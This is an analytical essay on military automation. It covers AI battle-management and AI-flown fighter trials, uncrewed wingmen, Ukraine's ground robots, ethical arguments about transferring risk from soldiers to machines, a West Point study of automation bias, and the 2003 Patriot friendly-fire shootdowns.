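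Sweeney also relies on a 2021 assessment by four serving officers that, in the near future, humans would outperform machines once a problem became complex enough. The September experiment fits poorly with that assessment, because its problems spanned several domains and the best tool still outperformed the humans. He would attribute this to overload, since a rising workload reduces people's ability to handle complexity but not the machine's. That is plausible, but it means the boundary between machine work and human work moves with the crew's workload and with each new generation of software, so a force can't fix it permanently in a job description.

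The moral part of the work also can't be neatly assigned to people. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who worked on the DASH project, said the AI frees people for high-level decisions that require moral judgment. But a battle manager choosing a weapon weighs the risk to civilians, among other factors. When software ranks the weapons, either its designers have decided how much that risk counts, or the ranking omits it and she has to account for it herself.

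### Software in the cockpit

At DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, eight teams entered software that flew simulated F-16 fighters in air combat. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights.

The conditions favoured the machine. The aircraft fought at close range with guns only, and the software always received its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can guarantee. It also made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in pilots' training, with no risk to itself from a collision. The trials nonetheless showed that software could outfly a skilled human in a fast contest with clear rules.

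DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI can fly. It first flew under AI control in December 2022, and in September 2023 it fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch off the AI, but did not need to during the dogfights. DARPA did not publish who won. The flights showed that the software could manoeuvre close to another aircraft within safety rules, which does not mean that it won the dogfights.

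DARPA chose dogfighting partly to study trust. A pilot who trusted software with the most violent manoeuvres could attend to the wider battle. The War Zone recounts an earlier DARPA test in which a pilot lacked that trust. He turned off the AI assistant in his cockpit before it could help because he was convinced that it would endanger him. Being able to turn the software off is the plainest form of the power to refuse it, whether or not he was right about the danger.

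### What a pilot would decide for an uncrewed wingman

The Air Force's practical use for such software is in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet directed by a pilot in a crewed fighter. General Atomics' prototype first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October, and the Air Force planned to decide on production in fiscal year 2026. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, used a planning figure of 1,000 aircraft, two for each of 500 fighters. That would eliminate no pilot positions, but it would add many combat aircraft without adding cockpits.

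In the Air Force's concept, the pilot gives the aircraft a task, such as searching an area or attacking a particular target, and a person authorises the use of weapons. The aircraft determines how to carry out the task, controlling its own speed and course, keeping its place in the formation, avoiding collisions and pointing its sensors. The pilot cannot fly it by remote control while she is flying her own fighter.

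She also depends on the uncrewed aircraft for information. If it is 50 miles ahead and reports an enemy fighter, she may be able to check the report against her own radar or another aircraft's. If she can't, she is relying on its identification when she authorises an attack. She has full formal authority either way, but she can exercise much judgment about the target only if she can check the report.

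The hardest case is when an aircraft loses contact with its pilot. It could fly home, wait at an agreed place, or finish an attack on a target the pilot had already picked. It could also go on choosing targets within an area and time the pilot had set beforehand, which would make it an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. Senator Schiff's bill would forbid this last option. The Air Force appears not to have published which rule its aircraft will follow in combat.

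Sweeney describes a mission in which fast, high-flying enemy fighters jam the American force. The escorting pilots die trying to intercept them, and the bombers go in unsupported. He suggests sending an autonomous aircraft against the fighters instead. This would spare pilots a dangerous job, but the jamming would probably cut the aircraft's link to the pilot directing it. An aircraft that turns back after losing the link leaves the bombers exposed, while one that stays may have to choose its own targets. The pilot can decide between those outcomes only before take-off or in flight before the jamming starts.

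### Kendall's argument from performance

At a Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies roundtable on 16 July 2026, Kendall said that machines can outperform human operators in some situations and that the force should then "let the AI do it", as Stassis (2026) reported in *‘Let the AI do it’*. He attached conditions about testing and about training people to work with the machines, including in simulation. He had himself ridden in an F-16 flown by AI. His book *Lethal Autonomy: The Future of Warfare* was due out that June, according to ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*.

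The argument is a serious one because it rests on effectiveness, which is the Air Force's own reason for teaming people with machines. If a machine evades missiles better alone than with a human approving each turn, keeping the human there loses aircraft and perhaps the battle. Vice President Vance's appeal to officers to guard their role as decision makers does not answer this argument, because other people bear the consequences when an officer guards a role that a machine would perform better.

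Hill and Gerras (2024), in *Beyond Belief*, an article for the Army War College, warned against confusing the claim that machines should not make lethal decisions with the claim that they cannot make them well. People who dislike the idea of machines making these decisions are tempted to believe that machines would make them badly. The warning is fair, but it also applies to Kendall's conclusion. Even if a machine performs a task better, whether it should be given the task depends on what else matters.

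Whether a machine is "better" depends on what is being measured. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses a distinction from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman between performance trust, which concerns whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system might find and hit vehicles very reliably while taking no account of the civilians beside them. Another might strike less often because its makers designed it to hold back. The first would score higher in a contest like AlphaDogfight, where the only other aircraft was an enemy, but a fighter in real airspace also has to avoid attacking airliners and friendly aircraft.

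A machine that is better than pilots on average may still be worse to depend on alone, because every aircraft running the same software shares its faults. If each of 100 pilots has a one in 100 chance of misreading a certain enemy trick, on average one will misread it and the rest can carry on. If 100 aircraft run the same software, and it has a one in 100 chance of containing a fault that makes it misread the trick, the average is also one aircraft, but either all of them will fail or none will. An enemy who finds the fault can use it until somebody corrects it. Only testing against an inventive opponent is likely to reveal such faults. Kendall asks for testing, but the proposed cut to the Department's operational test office would make that harder.

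Responsibility is the most common objection, and Kendall's position can meet much of it. Craig Martell, Lockheed Martin's chief technology officer and formerly the Pentagon's first head of digital and AI matters, told Axios that an operator must train with an AI system and learn its errors, and that if she then chooses to use it, a mistake is her fault, according to 72news.ru's *В Lockheed Martin спрогнозировали союз людей и ИИ в войнах будущего*. Someone who releases a well-tested machine on a task she understands can answer for the result. But Martell's rule is much too harsh for a pilot whose commander ordered her to use the machine, or who never learned about a fault that the manufacturer knew of. The commander and the manufacturer made choices too, and blaming only the pilot would make her the "crumple zone" that Elish described.

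Kendall is most persuasive about tasks that depend on speed and geometry once someone has decided whom to fight, such as dodging a missile or flying the last seconds of an attack. Giving these tasks to software loses no human judgment, because a pilot in those seconds relies almost entirely on reflexes. He is least persuasive about deciding whether an unknown aircraft is hostile, and the published tests of AI pilots provide very little evidence of how well software does that.

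### Trust between airmen and machines

A force that hands such tasks to machines needs people who know when to rely on them. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) says that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. Some suppliers expect people to step back once they trust the machines. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes anti-drone weapons, described a progression in which humans begin in the loop and finish outside it. He has a product to sell, but he gives the same reason as the Air Force strategy, which is that drones arrive in large numbers and leave only seconds to react.

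Wood proposes a different relationship, in which the human is a handler, like someone who works with a military dog, rather than a user or supervisor. The comparison fits opaque software well because a handler cannot explain how the dog thinks, but she has trained with it, knows what distracts it and decides when to release it. If it bites the wrong person, nobody holds the dog responsible. Wood treats the analogy as a starting point and expects people to eventually regard such systems as collaborators.

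This describes the job of a fighter pilot with two uncrewed wingmen better than "human in the loop" does. Most of her judgment comes before an uncrewed aircraft acts, when she decides whether it is fit for the task, the weather and the enemy. She can make that decision well without approving each turn, but not if she first worked with the aircraft that morning.

The Air Force's buying plans make that familiarity harder to achieve. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the service should be able to "plug and play", replacing one piece of software with a better one whenever it appears. That is sensible purchasing, but new software may change an aircraft's behavior overnight, which doesn't happen with a dog. The crew's knowledge of the aircraft's habits would then be out of date, perhaps without their noticing. Kendall thinks simulations and exercises will be key to building trust between operators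 and their uncrewed aircraft. If crews are to know their aircraft as handlers know their dogs, they would have to repeat at least some of this training after every significant update, which would slow the updates down.

The DASH events come closer to this model than their speed records suggest, because battle managers spent two weeks beside the programmers, finding faults and seeing them corrected. According to the official account of the September event, trust in the AI rose steadily. That is an improvement only if crews trusted the AI when it was right. The Air Force has not published how many bad plans crews caught or how many good ones they rejected, so readers cannot tell whether crews learned when to trust the software or became more willing to accept whatever it proposed.

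On the available evidence, battle managers in these experiments still exercised judgment. They corrected plans, added what the software had missed and taught its makers how they think, which they could do because they had learned to build plans by hand. It is too early to say whether the same is true for the pilots of uncrewed wingmen, and much depends on the rule for what happens when the link is lost. If the software fails, the battle management crew has to make the plans itself, which in September took about 19 minutes per plan, and roughly half of the plans were right. Crews who have only ever edited a machine's drafts would probably do worse.

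## Ground robots in place of infantry in Ukraine

Ukraine's declared aim is to replace people with ground robots, uncrewed vehicles on wheels or tracks that soldiers mostly drive by remote control. Ukrainian forces use them to carry supplies to the front and bring back the wounded. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026), officials describe the robots as "standing in for people where the danger is greatest". This conflicts less with the American promise than the title suggests, because the ministry wants to replace only the soldier's presence under fire.

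### Targets and reasons

In February 2025 the defence minister, Rustem Umerov, spoke of reducing casualties by giving dangerous tasks to drones and robots. By August an officer in the Land Forces command, Volodymyr Rovensky, was asking for robotic systems that could "replace the infantry", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles*.

In April 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that robots should do all front-line logistics and that the ministry would contract 25,000 of them by the end of June, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026). In late August the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) put the total contracted at more than 22,000. The ministry had apparently missed its target, although it had contracted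 nearly twice as many robots as in all of 2025.

Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi's Third Army Corps has the most ambitious plan. It wants to replace about a third of its front-line troops with robots by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* is more cautious, saying that units that use robots heavily could need up to 30 percent fewer front-line infantry by then, and perhaps 80 percent fewer eventually. The corps does not appear to have published its progress.

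Officials say the main reason for using ground robots is to save lives. Both sides' drones attack almost anything that moves in a belt 5 to 30 miles deep along the front, so trucks cannot reach the forward positions. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) mentions soldiers who had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Mint's *Unmanned frontline* gives Ukraine's shortage of soldiers as a second reason.

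Some officers dislike the word "replace". Lev Pashko, chief of staff of the Azov brigade, called ground robots "workhorses" and not replacements for soldiers, according to razomua.media's *A robot doesn't bleed*. In the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Jorge Rivero, a retired American Marine, writes that Ukraine's goal is "not to replace soldiers but to keep them out of kill zones". The disagreement is mostly about wording, because a robot that keeps a soldier out of a kill zone has replaced her there. Biletskyi's plan differs because it concerns how many infantry a stretch of front needs.

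### Supply and evacuation

The ministry counted 7,511 robot missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to Slovo i Dilo's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). The ten monthly counts total about 171,000 missions, all of them for supply or evacuation. The ministry says it verified each October mission through DELTA, the military's battlefield software.

Units have a reason to report every trip, because each confirmed mission earns them points that they can spend on drones, jammers and more robots, as Channel 24's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026) explains. Over roughly the first five months of the year, the number of units reporting missions rose from 117 to 230, according to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*. Each unit averaged about 64 missions in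 January and 61 in May, so nearly all the growth in missions up to then came from additional units, some of which may have used robots earlier without reporting it. By October the monthly total of missions had more than doubled again, but no comparable count of units seems to be public.

A ground robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms. The Third Assault Brigade, which belongs to Biletskyi's corps, told Bidochko's source that its robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian drones strike 77,000 Russian targets in October* reports that the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put October 2025 deliveries for all the armed forces at nearly 300 tonnes. One brigade is unlikely to have delivered as much in January 2026 as all the armed forces did three months earlier, so the two figures probably count different trips.

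The Kyiv Post visited a battalion that supplies a whole brigade by robot. By the paper's figures, the battalion delivers ten tons to forward positions in a typical week, or about 43 tons a month, but up to 370 tons a month across the brigade. If those numbers are comparable, most of the cargo does not travel the last and deadliest stretch, so tonnage is a poor measure of how much danger the robots have taken over.

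Evacuations are easier to interpret because someone would otherwise have had to go. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a robot about 12 kilometres each way to fetch a casualty. The trip took 12 hours, a drone hit the robot and the operators briefly lost contact with it, but the wounded soldier survived. In another case, a soldier had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Ukrainian forces lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh brought him back. The Third Assault Brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the dead.

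President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in April that 22,000 missions had spared as many soldiers the war's most dangerous work. The number of lives saved must be lower, since most supply runs would have ended safely and one soldier could have made many of them. If one run in 100 by people would have ended in a death or injury, a rate invented for illustration, robots prevented about 314 casualties in October. The General Staff claims that robotic platforms have cut casualties by up to 30 percent, but Rivero, who relays the figure, gives no method or period for it.

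### Positions without soldiers

Combat makes up only about 2 percent of the Third Assault Brigade's robot tasks. Ukrainian forces also use robots to lay and clear mines, and have carried out dozens of assaults with armed robots, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The famous cases are combat missions, and the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence for the supply runs.

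In July 2025 the Third Assault Brigade attacked a fortified Russian position in the Kharkiv region with aerial drones and ground robots carrying explosives. According to the brigade, quoted in Defense One (2026), the surviving Russians surrendered as another robot approached a wrecked dugout, and drones guided them to Ukrainian lines. Zelenskyy later called this the first capture of an enemy position by unmanned platforms alone. Fedorov, by then out of office, nevertheless launched an "Army of Robots" in September 2026 with the goal of taking a Russian position without infantry within a year (YAC News, *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots*, 2026). He may have meant a larger or more repeatable operation.

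The corps also says that one robot with a heavy machine gun defended a crossroads for 45 days that summer without any Ukrainian deaths, a claim its spokesperson made in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). In Charter97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026), Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the corps' robot strike company NC13, said that only the robot was at the position, because "robots don't bleed".

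However, the robot did not stay in position continuously. It moved forward each day to watch and fire and returned to cover each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. Other accounts mention servicing every two days. These versions are compatible, but all of them originate with the unit, and Zinkevych gave part of his account to the robot's manufacturer. The case shows that a robot could do an infantry team's job at one crossroads, but not that robots can hold a line at night or against a large attack.

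By early November 2026, Russian military channels were reporting a larger attack, in which 28 robots from the Third Army Corps had advanced near Lyman without infantry. They listed 18 robots with anti-tank launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight packed with explosives, and said that Russian drones had stopped them. Focus' *Без единого пехотинца* noted that Ukraine had not confirmed the assault. Channel 24's *Перший в історії штурм виключно роботами* treated it as a success because no Ukrainian infantry were at risk. If the Russian account is right, though, the assault spared soldiers but failed to take the ground.

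### The people behind the robot

Operators run almost all of these missions by remote control, steering by video over satellite links, radio, fibre-optic cable or relays carried by drones. Some robots have software that helps with aiming. Channel 24 also describes a tactic in which large drones drop robots behind Russian lines and the robots then move towards set targets on their own. No one seems to have published the share of missions that use any such autonomy. When Reuters reporters visited NC13's command centre, the operators themselves decided to fire a robot's machine gun into a line of trees, and did so using handheld controllers.

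Those operators are safer than infantry, but they are still in danger. The man who controlled the robot at the crossroads was about 10 kilometres away, within the deadly belt that the Jamestown Foundation describes. Repair crews also have to work near the front. Rivero reports that brigades attach workshops of ten to twelve people to their unmanned-systems battalions, but gives no standard number of people per robot.

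One unit's log shows that its robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or almost five hours per trip. If that were typical, a rough estimate is that October's missions took about 154,000 hours, with some 200 robots moving at any moment. That would require at least 600 drivers on eight-hour shifts, plus mechanics, crews for the drones overhead and people to cover days off. A soldier on foot who could carry 25 kilograms would need ten trips to move one robot's load of 250 kilograms, so the robots probably still save a good deal of labour.

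This helps explain why two writers describe the same machines differently. Bidochko says the fleet mainly takes over labour. Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering* argues that robots appeal to Ukraine because they reduce casualties, not because they reduce the number of posts to fill. Hauling by robot may well take fewer people than hauling on foot, while an assault with robots takes many people who do not appear in the video.

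The robots therefore mainly take people's place in danger, and they also take over carrying. Some infantry posts at the front disappear, but new posts appear in command centres and workshops, and an army short of soldiers has little reason to discharge anyone. People still make most of the decisions. Officers of the corps told Bidochko's source that the robots let junior officers make more decisions themselves, because a shared live picture lets them coordinate without waiting for approval from above. This is empowerment in the American sense, although the force's leaders talk openly of replacement.

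In some places, the force may not be able to manage without the robots. Units in Pokrovsk and neighbouring Myrnohrad moved 90 percent of their supplies by robot, according to Rivero. Russian jamming regularly breaks the links to the robots, and soldiers then have to carry supplies on foot or wait. Robots also cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. In October 2026, soldiers of the 63rd Brigade spent two days getting eight civilians out of Lyman, three of them in wheelchairs. A robot unit helped with transport, but when a drone attacked, one soldier shielded the civilians and was badly wounded, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Бійці 63-ї ОМБр вивели 8 цивільних із Лиману*.

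### The duty to avoid unnecessary risk

The philosopher Bradley Strawser gave the standard argument for this kind of replacement in *Moral Predators* (2010), which defends remotely piloted aircraft. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, anyone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not, other things being equal, expose that person to a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The safer means must also not violate justice or make the world worse.

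Under the principle, a commander has a duty to use a remotely controlled machine instead of a person for a justified military job if the machine can do it without a significant loss of capability. Anyone who wants to send a person has to explain what the extra danger achieves. Strawser compared this with bomb disposal, where few people would defend sending a technician to a device that a robot could reach. He did not extend the argument to weapons that choose their own targets.

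The principle plainly covers most Ukrainian supply runs, since water is no more useful when a soldier risks her life to deliver it. It also justifies the loss of the six robots. Small Wars Journal puts the price of an armed ground robot at $10,000 to $30,000, so seven would cost at most $210,000, which a commander can reasonably spend to bring back one soldier without risking several others. But robots can't clear trenches properly, so infantry must take that risk if the attack is necessary.

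It is hard to judge whether the machine does the job "as well" and for whom it makes the job safer. In Afghanistan, Rivero once took nearly 40 minutes to drive a bomb-disposal robot down a ravine, because its four cameras didn't show what the tracks were about to hit. The rest of his team sat exposed while he drove. When the link failed, the team leader had to disarm the bomb by hand. The robot may still have been the right choice, but a commander who applies Strawser's principle also has to count the risk to the waiting team.

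Critics object that governments will go to war more readily if their own soldiers don't die. Strawser replied, in effect, that the same reasoning would count against body armour, and that a commander may not endanger soldiers now to restrain politicians in the future. This is a convincing answer to a commander, because sending a Ukrainian sergeant through a minefield doesn't make the next war less likely, and Ukraine did not choose the current war.

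This argument is less convincing as an answer to a parliament. Fear of casualties restrains governments, and a government without that fear may fight wars it would otherwise have avoided. Russia has ground robots too and could use them to sustain an invasion with fewer Russian deaths. Strawser's principle wouldn't justify this, because it applies only to good goals, but Russia can still buy the machines. The objection is best read as a case for stricter political control over the use of force, not for putting people back into supply trucks.

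The worry about civilians applies more directly to commanders. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must accept some risk themselves to reduce the harm they do to civilians. An infantryman can walk up to a house and look inside, but a robot's operator may have only a poor picture, since Rivero reports that weak satellite connections degrade the video. The 63rd Brigade's rescue of eight people shows that civilians still lived under fire around Lyman, where the corps uses armed robots. If an operator cannot tell such people from soldiers, the robot is not doing the job as well as infantry would, and Strawser's own condition rules it out.

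However, an operator who isn't in danger can also wait before shooting. A frightened soldier at close range may shoot at a figure in a doorway because hesitating could kill her. The brigade's account of the July 2025 surrender supports this a little, because its operators had another explosive robot on the way but took prisoners instead. Whether distance protects civilians depends on what the operator can see and what her orders allow. Ukraine seems to have published nothing that compares civilian harm from robots with civilian harm from infantry.

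Suzy Killmister raised a different danger in *Remote Weaponry* (2008). If one side removes all its soldiers from the battlefield, the other has nobody there it can lawfully attack, and may attack civilians in its opponent's country instead. Ukraine is far from that situation, because its infantry still hold the front. But as robots do more, their operators, workshops and factories become more valuable targets, and a force that places them among civilians shifts some of the danger to those civilians.

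In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn questioned whether a side that faces no risk has the right to kill. He argued that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who are personally innocent because each side threatens the other. When one side faces no risk, its fighting begins to resemble police work. Police may use force only against people who are guilty of something, and a conscript in a trench may have done nothing wrong.

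Kahn's argument fits a pilot who flies a drone from another continent better than an operator 10 kilometres from Russian guns. Even for the distant pilot, it implausibly implies that killing becomes less justified each time an army improves its armour. More plausibly, a Russian soldier is a legitimate target because he threatens Ukrainians in general, whether or not he can reach the operator. Kahn is more convincing about restraint. Once an enemy can neither hurt anyone nor escape, the case for killing rather than capturing him is much weaker, and an operator who does not fear for her own life has less excuse for ignoring a white flag.

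### When soldiers are scarce

Ukraine uses robots both to reduce casualties and to make up for a shortage of soldiers, and these goals can conflict. If a commander mainly wants fewer casualties, a soldier who no longer has to carry ammunition can rest or work farther back. If he mainly lacks soldiers, he will need her somewhere else. Rivero counts it as a benefit that lower casualties leave "more infantry available for offensive operations", but an offensive is at least as dangerous as a supply run, so a soldier moved from one to the other is no safer. Strawser's principle permits this reassignment if the new risk is necessary. Detecting it would require casualty figures for the same units over time, which Ukraine keeps secret, because a count of robot missions doesn't show what the soldiers did instead.

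South Korea is also short of soldiers, although it is not fighting a war. In March 2023 its defence ministry announced Defence Innovation 4.0, a plan for AI and uncrewed systems, and gave the falling number of young people available for service as one reason. According to ministry figures that a member of parliament released in August 2025, the armed forces had about 450,000 troops, a fifth fewer than six years earlier. Few of those troops face enemy fire, so the machines would mainly fill posts for which the country has too few recruits. Nobody loses a job when a camera watches a stretch of border that no conscript is available to guard, but the military may not restore the post if the birth rate recovers.

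## The West Point experiment on trust in machine advice

Ukrainian operators seldom have to decide whether to believe a machine, because they mostly drive their robots themselves. Staff who approve targets or plans proposed by software face that decision all day, but their militaries have published almost nothing about how often these staff catch a bad recommendation. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. In a simple identification task, the cadets followed wrong advice from an algorithm less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. The researchers call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

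### The task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had already used the same design in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could identify the aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds, with a clear view and no time limit, and learned after each whether they were right.

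Participants then completed ten more rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and only part of the aircraft visible. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden. After the first answer, a supposed teammate usually offered advice. The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The researchers varied all this at random, along with whether the advice was correct, so it was wrong about half the time. After the advice, participants saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In about one round in nine, they got no advice and their first answer stood.

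### Separating the two errors

The first answer shows what a person thought before the machine had any influence. Researchers can use it to distinguish automation bias from the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people answer correctly, and the algorithm then gives them a wrong answer. If 18 switch to it, the automation bias rate is 18 percent. Another 100 people answer wrongly and then get correct advice. If 60 keep their wrong answers, the algorithm aversion rate is 60 percent. A group can have high rates of both errors, and training that reduces one may not reduce the other.

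The switching rate alone does not show whether people's answers got better or worse. In the example, 40 people switched for the better and 18 for the worse, so 58 of the 200 switched, or 29 percent, and the number of correct answers rose from 100 to 122. If 18 had switched for the better and 40 for the worse, the switching rate would still have been 29 percent, but the number of correct answers would have fallen to 78.

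The aversion rate also depends on who is left out of the count. Suppose 100 more people answer correctly and the algorithm agrees with them. They all keep their answers, but they haven't refused any advice. A researcher who counted everyone who received correct advice and didn't switch would get 160 out of 200 and report an aversion rate of 80 percent instead of 60.

### How experience changes reliance

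Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured switching. They scored each respondent's background in AI on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Respondents with the least background had a 20 percent chance of switching after advice from the algorithm. The chance peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent at the top of the index. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

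The drop at the top of the index is less certain than it appears. The 16 percent figure seems to be the fitted curve's value for a perfect score, which no respondent reached. For the highest scores in the sample, the same curve gives about 19 percent, close to the 20 percent for beginners.

The share of switches that were improvements is better evidence that experience helps. In the invented example, 40 of the 58 switches were improvements, or 69 percent. Among real respondents who had done badly in practice, this share rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course like the one the Marine Corps requires could make them more willing to follow a machine's advice before they have learned when to reject it.

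### What the cadets did

Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table gives the main results as percentages. The last row covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

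| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77 | 52 |
| Switched after an algorithm's advice | 6.5 | 12.1 |
| Switched after a human analyst's advice | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5 | 11.7 |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6 | 11.4 |
| Followed wrong advice from an algorithm (adjusted) | 8.3 (4.4–12.1) | 18.2 (15.0–21.3) |

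The adjustment in the last row accounts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. The cadets' advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The model's estimate is compatible with cadets' odds of following wrong advice being about a fifth to four fifths lower than civilians'. Cadets made this error in only 20 rounds. The switching rates are also uncertain, because the paper's summary tables give overall rates of 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, about twice those in its text, though cadets switched less in both.

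The researchers had also expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion, but the rates were almost the same, at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. They treated this as evidence against their hypothesis, but these rates probably don't measure aversion. The paper describes the rounds in question as ones where the advice contradicted the first answer, yet it counts 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, about as many as all the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm. The participants counted as averse therefore seem to include many who were right from the start and received advice that agreed with them, like the extra 100 people in the invented example.

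The automation bias figures seem to have a milder version of the same problem, because they include rounds in which the first answer was already wrong. Civilians probably had more of those rounds, so the true gap between the groups may be wider than the table shows.

### What training can explain

Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training, which includes instruction in AI and in making decisions with serious consequences, makes appropriate use more likely. But they say that they cannot prove this and that the cause is beyond the scope of their paper. They had no comparable group of cadets without the training. The result could also reflect West Point's selection of its students, the civilians coming from nine countries, or the spread of chatbots in the three years between the surveys.

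Two results suggest that instruction in AI is not the main explanation. In the researchers' model, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Cadets also switched answers 5.6 percentage points less often than civilians after advice from an algorithm and 5 points less often after advice from a human analyst, so their reluctance to switch had little to do with whether the advice came from a machine.

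Perhaps they were better at recognising aircraft. The civilians were right 52 percent of the time on the practice questions, when guessing would have given 50 percent, and a person who is guessing has no good reason to prefer her own answer to anyone else's. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five yes-or-no answers are a crude measure of skill. If skill explains the gap, people need to be able to do a task themselves to reject a machine's bad advice about it, and a force that lets the skill fade will also weaken its check on the software.

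Other results do fit the researchers' view that cadets' trust is better calibrated. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested, while civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The description did not predict accuracy in this experiment, but an officer using a real system should want to know how well its makers tested it. Cadets were also more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's benefits, yet more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans. Among civilians, more agreed than disagreed.

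### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-known military case of misplaced trust in automation involves Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. An operator has to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

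The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Both crew members died. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that a Patriot battery, following its rules for self-defence, had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the inquiry also named Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training as factors.

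After this, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led an Army laboratory's study of the shootings, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed in early April. Radar interference had produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the officer had unknowingly approved a shot. The first available launcher fired, and its interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18.

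The Defense Science Board (2005), which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, considered Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. The board traced the deaths to a complex chain of failures, including identification equipment that exercises had already shown to be poor and weak links between air-defence units. It also found that operators had learned to trust the software, and that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

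Because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles, even very accurate software can be dangerous to trust. Suppose, for illustration, that it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A crew that fired at every alarm would be firing at friendly aircraft nearly a third of the time.

It is debatable whether the operators showed automation bias in the strict sense, because they would need to have had evidence that should have changed their minds. An Army board thought the battalion officer had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. In 1992 he had warned about relying on the automatic mode, and the Army had since reduced crews' training and experience. CSET's *AI Safety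 and Automation Bias*, which compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system, concludes that an organisation's doctrine and training can produce automation bias. The West Point experiment could not measure this effect, because nobody with authority over the cadets told them to trust the algorithm.

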